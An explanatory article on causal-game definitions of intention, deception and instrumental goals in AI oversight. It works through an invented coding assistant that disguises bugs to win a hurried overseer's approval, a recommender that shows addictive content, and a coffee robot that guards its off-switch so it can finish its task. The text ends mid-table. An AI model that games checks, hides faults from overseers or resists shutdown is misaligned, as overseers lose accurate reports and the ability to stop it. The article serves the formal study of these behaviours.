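# Causal-game definitions of intention, deception and manipulation of human overseers

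## What is a causal game, and how does a human overseer appear in one?

A causal game is a mathematical model of a situation in which agents make decisions that affect one another. It consists of a diagram, probabilities for chance events, and payoffs for each agent. The diagram's arrows show what influences what and what each agent can see before acting. Causal games combine game theory's models of strategic behaviour with models of cause and effect. Researchers in AI safety use them to give exact meanings to words such as "intend", "deceive" and "manipulate" when the agent is an AI system.

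Much of the interest comes from systems whose reward depends on a person. Developers often train an AI system by having someone approve or rate its output and making the approved kind of behaviour more likely. This person is the overseer, a term that also covers anyone who can stop the system. An agent that gains from the overseer's approval can get more of it by doing better work or by influencing the judgement itself, for instance by hiding a fault, and the reward is the same either way.

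*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a recommender algorithm that earns 1 when a user watches what it shows and 0 otherwise. The user prefers comedy or drama with equal probability, and the algorithm knows which. The user watches anything that matches this preference and anything addictive, so the algorithm can earn the maximum either by always matching the preference or by always showing addictive content. Ward and colleagues call the first policy "helpful" and the second "manipulative". Both earn the same payoff, so any difference between them must lie in how they reach it, which a causal diagram can represent.

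### A diagram with one agent

Consider an invented case. A coding assistant receives a program with a bug, which is either easy or hard (B). The assistant makes a decision (D): it tries to repair the program, or it disguises the fault so that the usual tests pass. Afterwards the program is either working or broken (X). The overseer looks at part of the result and gives feedback (H), approval or rejection. The assistant's reward (U) is 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. The diagram has a main line and two further arrows:

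B ⇢ D → X → H → U, with B → X and D → H

B, X and H are chance variables. They describe the environment, which for now includes the overseer's feedback. D is a decision variable and U is a utility variable. Published diagrams usually draw chance variables as circles, decision variables as squares and utility variables as diamonds. A solid arrow means that one variable causally influences another. A dotted arrow into a decision is an information link, so B ⇢ D means that the assistant knows how hard the bug is before it acts. Because no arrow runs from B to H, the overseer learns about the bug's difficulty only through what the assistant hands over.

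Two paths lead from D to U. One passes through the program's condition, and the other, D → H → U, bypasses it.

Calculating anything with the diagram requires functions and probabilities. Adding them gives a structural causal influence model, which Ward and colleagues write as $\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{G}, F, P)$. $\mathcal{G}$ is the diagram, which cannot contain loops. For every variable except the decision, $F$ contains a structural function that determines the variable's value from the values of its parents (the variables with arrows into it). All randomness comes from background variables, which are independent of one another, and $P$ is their probability distribution.

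In the coding case, the functions make the program work if the assistant tried to repair it and the bug was easy, and leave it broken otherwise. A thorough overseer approves only working programs. A hurried overseer also approves disguised ones, but rejects honest repairs that failed. One background variable makes the bug easy with probability 0.8, and another makes the overseer thorough with probability 0.3.

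One assignment of values to all the background variables is a setting. There are four here. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its decision from what it observes, so for the assistant it is a function from the bug's difficulty to an action. Ward and colleagues confine themselves to a single decision and to deterministic policies, though an agent can still randomise if the model gives it a private random number to observe. Together, a setting $e$ and a policy $\pi$ fix everything that happens, and the expected utility of the policy is the average over settings:

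$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] = \sum_e P(e)\, U_\pi(e)$$

The table gives the assistant's reward in each setting under three of its four possible policies.

| Setting | Probability | Always repair | Always disguise | Repair easy bugs, disguise hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy bug, thorough overseer | 0.24 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Easy bug, hurried overseer | 0.56 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard bug, thorough overseer | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
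| Hard bug, hurried overseer | 0.14 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected utility | | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The fourth policy, which disguises easy bugs and tries to repair hard ones, earns 0.56. The selective policy is the best, and it does honest work wherever that earns more. Its entire advantage of 0.14 over constant repair comes from the setting in the fourth row, where the program is broken but the overseer approves it. An overseer who sampled this assistant's output would find sound repairs four times out of five.

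### Interventions and counterfactuals

An intervention changes, from outside, how a variable gets its value. Formally, it replaces the variable's structural function. A "hard" intervention fixes the value, as in do(X = working), while a "soft" one substitutes a new function, which may have different parents. Suppose someone replaces the overseer with one who approves a program exactly when it works. This removes the arrow D → H. Constant repair and the selective policy now both earn 0.80, so disguising hard bugs no longer has an advantage, and constant disguise earns nothing. Ward and colleagues use the same kind of intervention in the recommender example when they imagine a user who isn't tempted by addictive content.

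Intervening on a variable differs from observing it. Anyone who sees a working program from the selective assistant can conclude that the bug was easy. If someone instead makes the program work by other means, the probability that the bug was easy stays at 0.8, because X is downstream of B and changing an effect does not change its causes.

Counterfactual questions combine the two. Suppose the selective assistant has won approval for a program that turns out to be broken. Would it have won approval had it tried to repair the program? *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) answers such questions with a three-step method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first step uses the evidence to update the probabilities of the settings, and here only the hard bug with the hurried overseer fits. The second applies the intervention, setting D to "repair". The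 third recomputes what follows. The program is still broken, and the overseer sees it fail and does not approve it, so in this instance the approval depended on the disguise. Answering counterfactual questions generally requires the structural functions and background variables, not just probabilities for the effects of interventions, which is why these models have "structural" in their names.

### The overseer as a second agent

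So far the overseer has been a mechanism that is thorough or hurried by chance and has nothing at stake. Real overseers decide how closely to look, and they care whether they are right. A structural causal game can represent both. Hammond and colleagues define it as the same kind of model with a set of agents, each with its own decision and utility variables. Once every agent has a policy, the game becomes an ordinary causal model.

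In the coding case, suppose the overseer chooses in advance whether to inspect the program or skim it. This choice replaces the random attentiveness. Inspecting has the same effect as being thorough, and skimming has the same effect as being hasty. Neither side sees the other's choice before making its own. The overseer's utility is 1 for a correct verdict (approving a working program or rejecting a broken one) and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty if they inspect.

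What each should do now depends on the other. The standard way to close that circle is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Write $V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ for the total utility that agent $i$ can expect when it follows the policy $\pi_i$ and everyone else follows $\pi_{-i}$. The condition is that, for every agent $i$ and every other policy $\rho$ open to it,

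$$V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \ge V_i(\rho, \pi_{-i})$$

Suppose first that inspecting lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.3. Inspecting always gives the right verdict, which leaves the overseer with 0.7. Against the selective assistant, skimming gives the right verdict on the easy bugs and the wrong one on the hard bugs, for a payoff of 0.8. The overseer therefore skims, even though one broken program in five gets through, and the assistant collects its full reward of 1. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

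If inspecting subtracts only 0.1 from the overseer's utility, inspection yields 0.9 and the overseer inspects. Disguise then never succeeds, but in every equilibrium of this version the assistant still disguises at least half of the hard bugs. If it disguised fewer, skimming would be wrong less than 10% of the time and the overseer would stop inspecting. Disguising the bugs doesn't reduce the assistant's reward, since a hard bug earns it none whichever way it acts.

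This second version has many equilibria, as games often do. This affects any definition built on games, because a question such as "does the agent gain by influencing the overseer?" may have different answers in different equilibria. Hammond and colleagues therefore let the answer to a query be a set, with one entry per equilibrium, and allow questions about the whole set, such as whether something is true in every equilibrium. They also show that an equilibrium may not exist when agents randomise separately at each decision and forget what they knew earlier. An equilibrium does exist here, because each agent makes only one decision.

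Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) use a similar two-agent model in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and knows its own type. A target sees only whether the signaller defends or retreats, then chooses whether to attack. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one. The signaller gets 2 for avoiding attack and 1 for the action that suits its type, defending if strong or retreating if weak. In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. The human overseer of an AI system is often in the target's position, judging by a signal that the better-informed party chose.

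### Changes that the agents know about

When a game has more than one agent, the effect of an intervention can depend on whether the agents learn of it before they choose their policies. In the version where inspection lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.1, someone might make the assistant attempt an honest repair every time. An overseer who doesn't know this keeps inspecting and gets 0.9. An overseer who does know skims instead, because a failed honest repair is plain to see, and gets 1. Hammond and colleagues call the intervention post-policy in the first case and pre-policy in the second. They represent the difference by adding a node to the diagram for each agent's decision rule, with arrows from whatever the agent takes into account in choosing it. A pre-policy intervention acts on these added nodes and so affects the other agents' choices.

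One worked example of a causal game is a job market. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system observes the worker's education but not their temperament. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs a hard-working person 1 and a lazy one 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. If an onlooker observes that the worker went to university, the worker's expected payoff is 3.5 or 4, depending on the equilibrium. At 4, only hard workers attend, so attendance is evidence of temperament. If someone forces the worker to attend and the hiring system has no information about this, the payoff can fall as low as −1.5, because some of those forced are lazy and in one equilibrium the firm may reject graduates. If a publicly known lottery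 decides who attends, a degree is no longer evidence of temperament, the firm's best policy is to hire everyone, and the worker's expected payoff is 4.25.

In oversight, the same distinction separates secret audits from announced ones. A secret audit measures the agent's existing policy, whereas an announced one may change that policy.

### Game trees and earlier diagrams

Game theorists usually draw sequential games as trees. In an extensive-form game, as described in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025), each branch is a move, the payoffs are at the tips, and nodes that a player cannot tell apart form an "information set". Hammond and colleagues give procedures for converting trees into diagrams and back, and prove that both conversions preserve Nash equilibria.

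A causal game is better suited to causal questions than a game tree. A tree puts all events in a single order, so an intervention on an event can make it depend only on events earlier in that order. The answer to a counterfactual question can change with the order chosen, unless the modeller first moves all the randomness to the top of the tree. A tree also cannot show that one agent's decision rule depends on another's. Causal routes are hard to see in a tree as well. In the coding case, the arrow D → H would appear only as a pattern in the payoffs, which a reader would have to find by comparing branches.

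Game trees are better suited than causal diagrams to games that end early on some branches and continue on others, because a diagram of such a game has to include many irrelevant combinations of values. Game theorists have also studied trees far more thoroughly.

Hammond and colleagues trace causal games to two earlier kinds of diagram. Koller and Milch (2003) used multi-agent influence diagrams to represent and solve games efficiently, but the arrows in these diagrams did not have to be causal. Everitt and co-authors used single-agent causal influence diagrams to define incentives, including the instrumental control incentive, which is an incentive to influence something as a means to more utility. Structural causal games have both multiple agents and causal arrows.

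A single-agent diagram is often enough to analyze what an agent could gain by influencing its overseer. But it takes the overseer's habits as given, so it cannot represent an overseer who becomes less careful because the agent has been reliable, or more careful after growing suspicious.

### Whose picture of the world?

The same diagram can represent either the world as the agent believes it to be or the world as it is. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward and colleagues use the first kind of model to judge what an agent intends, since intentions usually depend on beliefs, and the second to infer intentions from behaviour, since an observer can intervene only on the actual world.

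The assistant's model of the game can differ from the true game by a single arrow. Suppose the coding assistant's model has no arrow from D to H, so it believes the overseer's verdict depends only on the true condition of the program. Disguising a hard bug then gains nothing in the assistant's model, although the arrow actually exists and the disguise gains it 0.14. A developer who draws the diagram with the arrow has found an opportunity for manipulation but has not yet shown that the assistant is aware of it. Conversely, an assistant that wrongly believes its overseer is careless may attempt disguises that never work.

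The first reading is harder to apply with two agents, because there are two sets of beliefs to represent. Hammond and colleagues assume that all agents know the parameters of the game, which amounts to a common prior, a single probability distribution from which everyone starts. They note that this assumption could be relaxed, and leave fine-grained subjective beliefs to future work. Bayesian games, in which each player has private information about their own type, also assume a common prior in the form that Vonk and colleagues describe, because the players share one prior over all the types. This assumption is demanding for human oversight, because an overseer seldom knows the probabilities on which a trained system acts, and the system may have learned beliefs about its overseer that no one has checked.

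## When does an agent intend an outcome?

Under the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, an agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would make the other action just as good for the agent. For example, Alice waters her plants and they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends their growth.

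Intention here means the intention with which an agent acts, or its reason for doing one thing rather than another. It does not cover intentions for the future, such as a plan to visit Rome next year. Older AI frameworks model agents through beliefs, desires and intentions, but usually treat intention as a primitive notion and are hard to combine with statistical learning. Ward and colleagues therefore consider them unsuitable for trained systems.

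The causal model here represents the agent's own beliefs about the world, which may be mistaken. Suppose Louis sets out to kill his uncle, but on the way he gets so nervous that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. In Louis's model, the pedestrian and the uncle are different people. He did not want to run over the pedestrian, and he did not intend to kill his uncle by doing so.

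### One outcome, several reasons, particular settings

Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. Bob would have no reason to light the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway, so he intends the payment. He would still want to light it if the car were going to burn anyway, so he does not intend the loss of the car, although he foresaw and caused it.

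The test needs refining when an agent has several reasons for acting. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and no single benefit would be enough to make her give. Giving also signs her up to a newsletter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each benefit is worth 3 and the donation costs 4, so giving is worth 5 overall. If one benefit were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth only 3, so under the simple test she would intend nothing. If two were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth 6, more than giving.

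In the second version of the test, an outcome counts as intended if it belongs to a set of outcomes that pass together and no smaller part of that set passes. Any two of Alice's three benefits form such a set, so she intends each one. The newsletter is never in such a set, because removing it from the guarantee makes no difference.

The third version distinguishes between settings of the background variables. For example, suppose a spy sends signals to enemy submarines to steer them into a minefield, which may lie to the east or the west. The spy intends them to go east in the settings where the mines are in the east, and west in the others. In some settings the signals don't arrive and the submarines pick a direction at random. If they then enter the minefield, the spy did not intentionally cause this, because it would have happened whatever the spy did.

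### The formal definition

Formalising the third version requires a way to guarantee an outcome in some settings while leaving it alone in others. Ward and colleagues call this a contextual intervention. Let $f$ be the function that normally determines a variable $Y$ from its parents, let $I$ be the function that an ordinary intervention would substitute, and let $w$ be a set of settings. In setting $e$, the contextual intervention gives

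$$Y = \begin{cases} I(\text{parents of } Y) & \text{if } e \in w \\ f(\text{parents of } Y) & \text{if } e \notin w \end{cases}$$

Now suppose that the agent follows the policy $\pi$. Let $\mathrm{REF}(\pi)$ be a set of reference policies, which are alternatives that the agent could have followed instead. The agent intentionally causes the values that the variables $O$ take in setting $e$ if three conditions hold:

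1. There is a set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$ that includes $O$, and a set of settings for each variable in $\mathbf{Y}$. The setting $e$ is in the sets that belong to $O$.
2. Some reference policy $\hat{\pi}$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\big[U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|W}}\big]$$

3. No smaller choice of variables or settings satisfies this inequality.

The left side is the expected utility of what the agent actually does. The right side is the expected utility of the alternative after a contextual intervention, which gives each variable in $\mathbf{Y}$ the value it would have had under $\pi$ in a chosen set of settings, $W$. If the inequality holds, the agent could switch to the alternative without losing expected utility, provided those outcomes were guaranteed. The third condition, subset-minimality, excludes side effects and lucky accidents.

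### The recommender and its reference policies

In this example, the recommender algorithm from the previous section has a policy of always showing addictive content, and the reference policy is to always show comedy. The figures below follow from the set-up, but Ward and colleagues do not print them.

| Setting | Probability | Always addictive | Always comedy | Always comedy, with "watch" fixed for drama lovers |
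|---|---|---|---|---|
| User prefers comedy | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| User prefers drama | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected utility | | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

With nothing fixed, the inequality fails, because 1 is more than 0.5. Fixing "watch" for drama lovers is enough to satisfy it, so the algorithm intends drama lovers to watch. It does not intend comedy lovers to watch, since they would have watched the comedy anyway. If the reference policy is to show only drama, the algorithm intends comedy lovers to watch, but not drama lovers.

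If the reference policy is the helpful one, which also earns 1, the inequality holds without fixing any outcomes. The smallest set of outcomes is therefore empty, so the algorithm intends nothing.

This result can be defended. The prospect of being watched explains why the algorithm doesn't show comedy to everyone, but it cannot explain a preference for addictive content over matching content, because both keep every user watching. Yet anyone worried about manipulation would ask about that preference. Ward and colleagues conclude that the algorithm intentionally causes watching with its addictive policy, reasoning that any alternative would be just as good if the user were certain to watch. That conclusion depends on comparing the addictive policy with a reference policy that does worse.

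The choice of reference policy also affects which intention the definition attributes to the coding assistant that repairs easy bugs and disguises hard ones. The assistant's advantage over always repairing comes from hard bugs that reach a hurried overseer, and holding the outcome at "approved" in those cases removes that advantage. Under this comparison, the assistant intends to win approval for a broken program. Its advantage over always disguising comes from easy bugs that reach a thorough overseer, so under that comparison it intends to win approval for a sound repair. An auditor who made only the second comparison would find no objectionable intention.

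The idea of a reference set comes from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. They suggest that the natural comparison is often with doing nothing or with what people expected the agent to do, and that the set should sometimes include the morally best action. In one of their examples, a man can save George, or he can save Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and subtracts 1 for the trouble of any rescue, so he saves George (9 against 8.5). He intends only to save George if the comparison is with doing nothing, but he also intends to keep his shoes clean if it is with the morally better act of saving Tom and Jim. For an AI system under human oversight, the honest policy corresponds to that better act, and the coding case shows why it belongs in the reference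 set.

Comparing an action with every possible alternative can also cause problems. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist who values each school and each clinic at 1. One programme supports five schools and four clinics, another supports two schools and five clinics, and each costs 1 to run. He picks the first, which is worth 8 after costs. If five schools were guaranteed either way, the second would be worth 9 and he would switch to it. The schools alone therefore explain his choice, and the definition implies that he does not intend the clinics. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose comparing the first programme only with doing nothing. Neither the schools nor the clinics alone then explain his choice, so he counts as intending both.

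This problem arises because, in their formula, the best policy in the reference set is chosen again for each smaller set of outcomes. Ward and colleagues' verbal definition differs from the formula, and their proofs keep the same alternative policy throughout the check. If the alternative is kept fixed in this way, the philanthropist intends to support the clinics whenever doing nothing is in the reference set, whatever else the set contains. Likewise, a recommender compared with both the comedy policy and the helpful one still intends drama lovers to watch. Enlarging the reference set can then add intentions but never remove any, which helps an auditor who is unsure what to include.

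### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition and its repair

The 2018 definition has two stages. An agent intends to affect a variable if the variable belongs to a minimal set that passes a test much like the one above, but without distinguishing settings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner needed sets to handle cases such as a bomber who wants two people dead and gains 50 from each death. If one death were guaranteed, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other person.

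The second stage identifies which value of the variable the agent intends. An agent intends to bring about a particular value if it intends to affect the variable, believes that this value might result from its action, and expects no other possible value to give it more utility. The last condition matters when, for example, a surgeon removes part of a cancerous lung knowing that the patient may die. The surgeon intends to affect whether the patient lives, but survival is the better of the two possible results, so the surgeon does not intend the death even if it happens.

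Ward and colleagues find two faults here. An agent can be classed as intending something it cannot influence, and as not intending the outcome it acted to bring about. Both faults appear if the recommender's user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the algorithm more reward than ordinary watching does.

Suppose, for illustration, that users fall asleep with probability 0.2 whatever the algorithm shows, and that this gives the algorithm a reward of 2. The waking users divide equally between comedy and drama lovers. Addictive content then has an expected reward of 1.2, and constant comedy has 0.8. The algorithm intends to affect what the user does, and the user action with the highest reward is falling asleep. Under the 2018 definition, the algorithm therefore intends the user to sleep and does not intend any waking user to watch. Under the newer definition, fixing "watch"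 for waking drama lovers raises the expected reward of constant comedy to 1.2, the same as addictive content, so nothing needs to be fixed for the sleepers. This definition gives the sensible answer that the algorithm intends waking drama lovers to watch.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed that the best-outcome clause fits uncertain actions badly. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the top prize, they write, but it would be odd to say that he intends to. They suggest that for hopes it may make sense to count all the reasonably good outcomes. Ward and colleagues' approach needs no ranking of outcomes, because an outcome counts only in the settings where it helps to explain the choice. The approach also handles their example of a robotic surgeon whose patient will certainly die without an operation and will probably die with one. Where the operation fails, the patient would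 have died without it too, so the death doesn't help explain the decision to operate.

The repaired definition still depends on the choice of variables. Suppose a student studies for an exam at a cost of 1. Studying brings good grades, worth 10 to her, and the grades bring a job, worth another 10. If the grades were guaranteed, the job would be too, so not studying would be worth 20, against 19 for studying. If only the job were guaranteed, not studying would be worth 10. The grades therefore pass the test on their own, so no minimal set contains the job. The definition then implies that she does not intend to get the job, even though it provides half the benefit of studying. Ward and colleagues' definition has the same implication because it keeps the minimality condition.

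Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get the expected answer by adding a variable for the student's sense of accomplishment from her grades and attaching the first 10 to it. The accomplishment and the job now form a minimal set, so she intends both, although only the modeller's description of her has changed.

In a version of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits a man and stops before reaching five others. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has only the variable for his death, and the death is what stops the trolley, the agent intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider the second model right for someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. That rule is reasonable for people, who can say what they imagined. For a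 trained AI system, choosing the variables would require some evidence about which events the system itself represents as separate.

Logics of intention have a related problem if they treat outcomes that the agent knows to be equivalent as interchangeable, because an agent who intends one then also intends the other. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) drops this rule and makes intentions depend on the practical question that the agent is trying to settle. A patient can then intend to have a tooth filled and believe that it will hurt without intending the pain. In a causal model, the patient's utilities exclude the pain from what the patient intends, but only if the pain has its own variable.

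### Intended outcomes and actual causes

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model. An "actual cause" is something that caused an outcome on a particular occasion. The simplest account is that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. This account fails when there is a backup cause. Suppose Suzy breaks a bottle by throwing a rock, but Billy would have thrown his rock and broken it if she hadn't. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break, even though it would have broken without her throw.

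The definition in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore allows some other facts to stay as they were. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if:

- both occurred;
- changing the event, while holding some (possibly empty) set of other variables at their actual values, would have changed the outcome;
- no part of the event would do by itself.

Holding fixed that Billy did not throw, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw caused it to break.

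The proof of the theorem relies on the minimality of the set of settings in which the outcome is guaranteed. Suppose the agent intends an outcome in some setting where the reference policy would have produced the same outcome. Guaranteeing the outcome in that setting would then have no effect, so the setting could be dropped from the set, which contradicts minimality. The reference policy must therefore lead to a different outcome in that setting, which means that the agent's decision changed the outcome.

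Ward and colleagues state as a corollary that an agent never intentionally causes an outcome that would be the same under all its policies. They use this property to rule out the case of the sleeping user and to answer the objection that an agent might intend what it cannot influence. The corollary holds when the agent acts for a single outcome, but it can fail when the agent acts for several outcomes in combination.

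Suppose a burglar can cut the power to a bank or stay at home. Cutting the power opens the vault and silences the alarm, which otherwise rings whenever the vault is open. The burglar gains 1 if the vault is open and the alarm is silent, and nothing otherwise. If he stays at home, the vault stays shut, so the alarm is silent under both policies. If he stayed at home and only an open vault were guaranteed, the alarm would ring and he would gain nothing. If only a silent alarm were guaranteed, the vault would stay shut and he would again gain nothing. Staying at home becomes as good as cutting the power only if both outcomes are guaranteed, so he intends both, even though the alarm is silent whichever policy he chooses.

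The definition seems right about the burglar, who cuts the power partly to keep the alarm quiet, but the corollary seems too strong. The theorem still holds. If the vault had been open and he had not cut the power, the alarm would have rung, so cutting the power is an actual cause of the silence in the technical sense. The published proof fails here because it compares the two decisions without holding anything else fixed. Holding the other intended outcomes at their actual values, which the definition of actual cause permits, corrects the proof in general. So the repair to the 2018 definition works for outcomes like the user's falling asleep, though not quite in the form that Ward and colleagues state.

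The converse of the theorem is false, because Bob's fire was an actual cause of the loss of Alice's car, but he did not intend that loss. The theorem also doesn't establish anything about causes in the real world when the agent's model is wrong.

### Ashton's desiderata and foreseen side effects

In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) starts from criminal law and aims for a definition that courts and developers could apply to an algorithm that learned to do something criminal without being told to. The 2021 version lists twelve desiderata, and Ward and colleagues check their own definition against seven of them.

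| Desideratum | Met? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent foresees that its action can cause the result | Yes | The decision is an actual cause in the agent's own model |
| The result need only be foreseeable, not likely | Yes | Any probability above zero will do |
| Foreseeability and causation are judged from the agent's point of view | Yes | The model represents the agent's beliefs |
| Intent does not depend on success | Yes, with a qualification | The test uses the agent's model, not what really happened |
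| Whoever intends an end intends the necessary means | Yes, in the examples given | Guaranteeing a necessary step would let the agent skip it |
| Side effects can be indirectly intended | No | The definition covers only direct intent |
| Intending a future result requires commitment to the future actions | Yes, in a limited sense | The agent chooses a whole policy |

The second and fourth rows matter for long shots, such as when an assassin fires from so far away that a hit is very unlikely, but kills the target. Ashton holds that the law should still find direct intent, since otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the assassin intends the death in the settings where the bullet hits, however improbable they are. In the settings where it misses, he causes no death, so he can't have caused one intentionally. He still intends to kill,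 but this has to be inferred from his policy rather than from the setting that occurred.

The definition counts the means to an intended outcome as intended, and courts treat means in much the same way. Ashton cites an English case in which a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The court found that he had intended to corrupt a public official, regardless of his further purpose. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot that fetches coffee. To do so, it must acquire beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished, and it intends all of these. Intended means like these link intention to instrumental goals, which the next section covers.

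The commitment in the table's commitment row is weaker than it looks, because the definition covers only agents with one decision. Such an agent commits by choosing a rule at the outset. The definition does not cover an agent that makes a plan and might later abandon it.

The unmet desideratum concerns the difference between direct and indirect intent. An agent directly intends a result that it aims at, as an end or as a means. It indirectly or "obliquely" intends side effects that it knows to be practically certain. In the standard example, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers but knows they will die if the bomb goes off. English law can treat such indirect intent as sufficient for murder.

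*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) applies the 2018 definition to the bomber. The insurance payout is worth 100 to him, going shopping instead is worth 1, and the deaths have some negative value $k$. Planting the bomb gives him $100 + k$. If the payout were guaranteed, shopping would give him 101, so he intends the payout. He does not need the deaths, so he does not directly intend them. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same result for the same reason.

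Ashton's remedy is an extra clause. Suppose that an agent takes action $a$ intending some outcome $\hat{o}$. It obliquely intends a side effect $o^*$, at a confidence threshold $C$ between 0 and 1, if either

$$P_a(o^*) > C \quad \text{or} \quad P_a(o^* \mid \hat{o}) > C$$

where $P_a$ is the probability given that the agent does $a$. The second inequality is for unreliable bombs. If the bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, the deaths are unlikely, but they are certain given that the bomber gets his money. Neither inequality mentions utility, so a court would not need to establish how the agent felt about the side effect, or exactly what it was aiming at.

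The clause could be added to Ward and colleagues' definition just as easily, since it requires only that the agent directly intends something. It needs a limit, though, because without one, as Ashton notes, the bomber in the bomb example also obliquely intends not to go shopping. A harder case from the legal literature is a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury but that the fire would kill. Lawyers want to exempt him because his purpose was to prevent harm. The formula exempts him only if the model treats injury and death as values of a single variable, which is the same difficulty that arises in the trolley case.

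Other definitions distinguish aims from side effects less well. In *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), an agent shows evidence of intending to reach a set of states if its policy maximises the probability of reaching them, among the policies chosen for comparison. An advantage of this definition is that it doesn't require the agent's utilities. But Bob's fire is certain to destroy Alice's car, so setting it maximises the probability of that outcome. He therefore shows as much evidence of intending to destroy the car as of intending to collect the insurance.

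*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also treats intention as the reason for a choice, but the choice it considers is how an algorithm is designed. An outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's structure. This definition avoids having to discover what a system believes, but the designers' reasons may differ from the system's, since training can give a system aims that its designers never had. Ward and colleagues test for intent without first establishing the agent's beliefs, by checking whether it changes its policy once the outcome is guaranteed.

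A definition that leaves out indirect intent can miss foreseen side effects that weaken human oversight. Suppose a coding assistant writes confident explanatory comments because its reward includes a bonus for them. It foresees that the comments will lead reviewers to check less carefully, but it would write them even if the reviewers were going to be careless anyway. If the carelessness never affects its reward, the assistant does not intend it under this definition, even if it is entirely predictable and lets many faults through.

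## What is an instrumental goal, and when does a diagram rule one out?

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps bring about something else the agent wants. Such goals matter for oversight because an agent may resist shutdown just to finish its task.

Ward and colleagues' coffee robot, from the previous section, has three instrumental goals: getting beans, running the espresso machine and staying switched on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it earns 1 for delivering coffee and 0 otherwise, and that someone tries to switch it off on one run in five. The robot chooses a complete plan at the start. The plan it chooses includes all three steps, including guarding the switch, and always succeeds. The table compares this plan with three others that each omit one step.

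| Shorter plan | Expected utility | Guaranteed outcome | Expected utility with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't fetch beans | 0 | The beans are there | 1 |
| Don't operate the machine | 0 | The machine runs | 1 |
| Don't guard the switch | 0.8 | The robot stays on when someone tries to switch it off | 1 |

Each guarantee makes the shorter plan as good as the full one, so under the definition in the previous section the robot intends all three outcomes. It also intends the coffee, since guaranteeing the coffee would have the same effect. In runs where nobody touches the switch, it does not intend to stay on, because it would have stayed on anyway. The robot's utility contains no term for its own survival, so it guards the switch only to get the coffee.

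This test requires a particular policy to examine. A designer may want to know, before training anything, which instrumental goals a set-up could reward.

### The incentive to control a variable

A variable can be an instrumental goal only if the agent's decision can affect it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) therefore rejects as too broad a definition that counts any variable the agent could gain from magically controlling. Under that definition, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even with no means of doing so. In the paper's main example, a lecturer who wants good test results decides whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer would gladly cure any sick students, but the decision doesn't affect who is sick.

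Their alternative considers only the control the agent has through its decision, and isolates the part that passes through one variable. They called the result a control incentive. In 2021, Everitt and co-authors used the name "instrumental control incentive", which later work has kept. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain it by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the chosen variable, and the other has all the remaining effects. If the first copy affects the agent's utility, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on that variable.

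To write this formally, let $X_d$ be the value that the variable $X$ would take if the decision were $d$. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the agent's utility if $X$ takes that value while everything else responds to the decision that the agent really makes. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, the agent can find itself with some observation $\mathbf{pa}_D$ (of positive probability) for which some alternative decision $d$ gives

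$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}_D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}_D]$$

Statisticians who study how a treatment works through an intermediate variable know this difference as a natural indirect effect.

The coding assistant's only optimal policy is to repair easy bugs and disguise hard ones. The next table shows how its expected reward changes if a single variable responds as though the assistant had taken the other action.

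| Variable | Bug | Expected reward under the optimal policy | Expected reward if only this variable responds to the other action |
|---|---|---|---|
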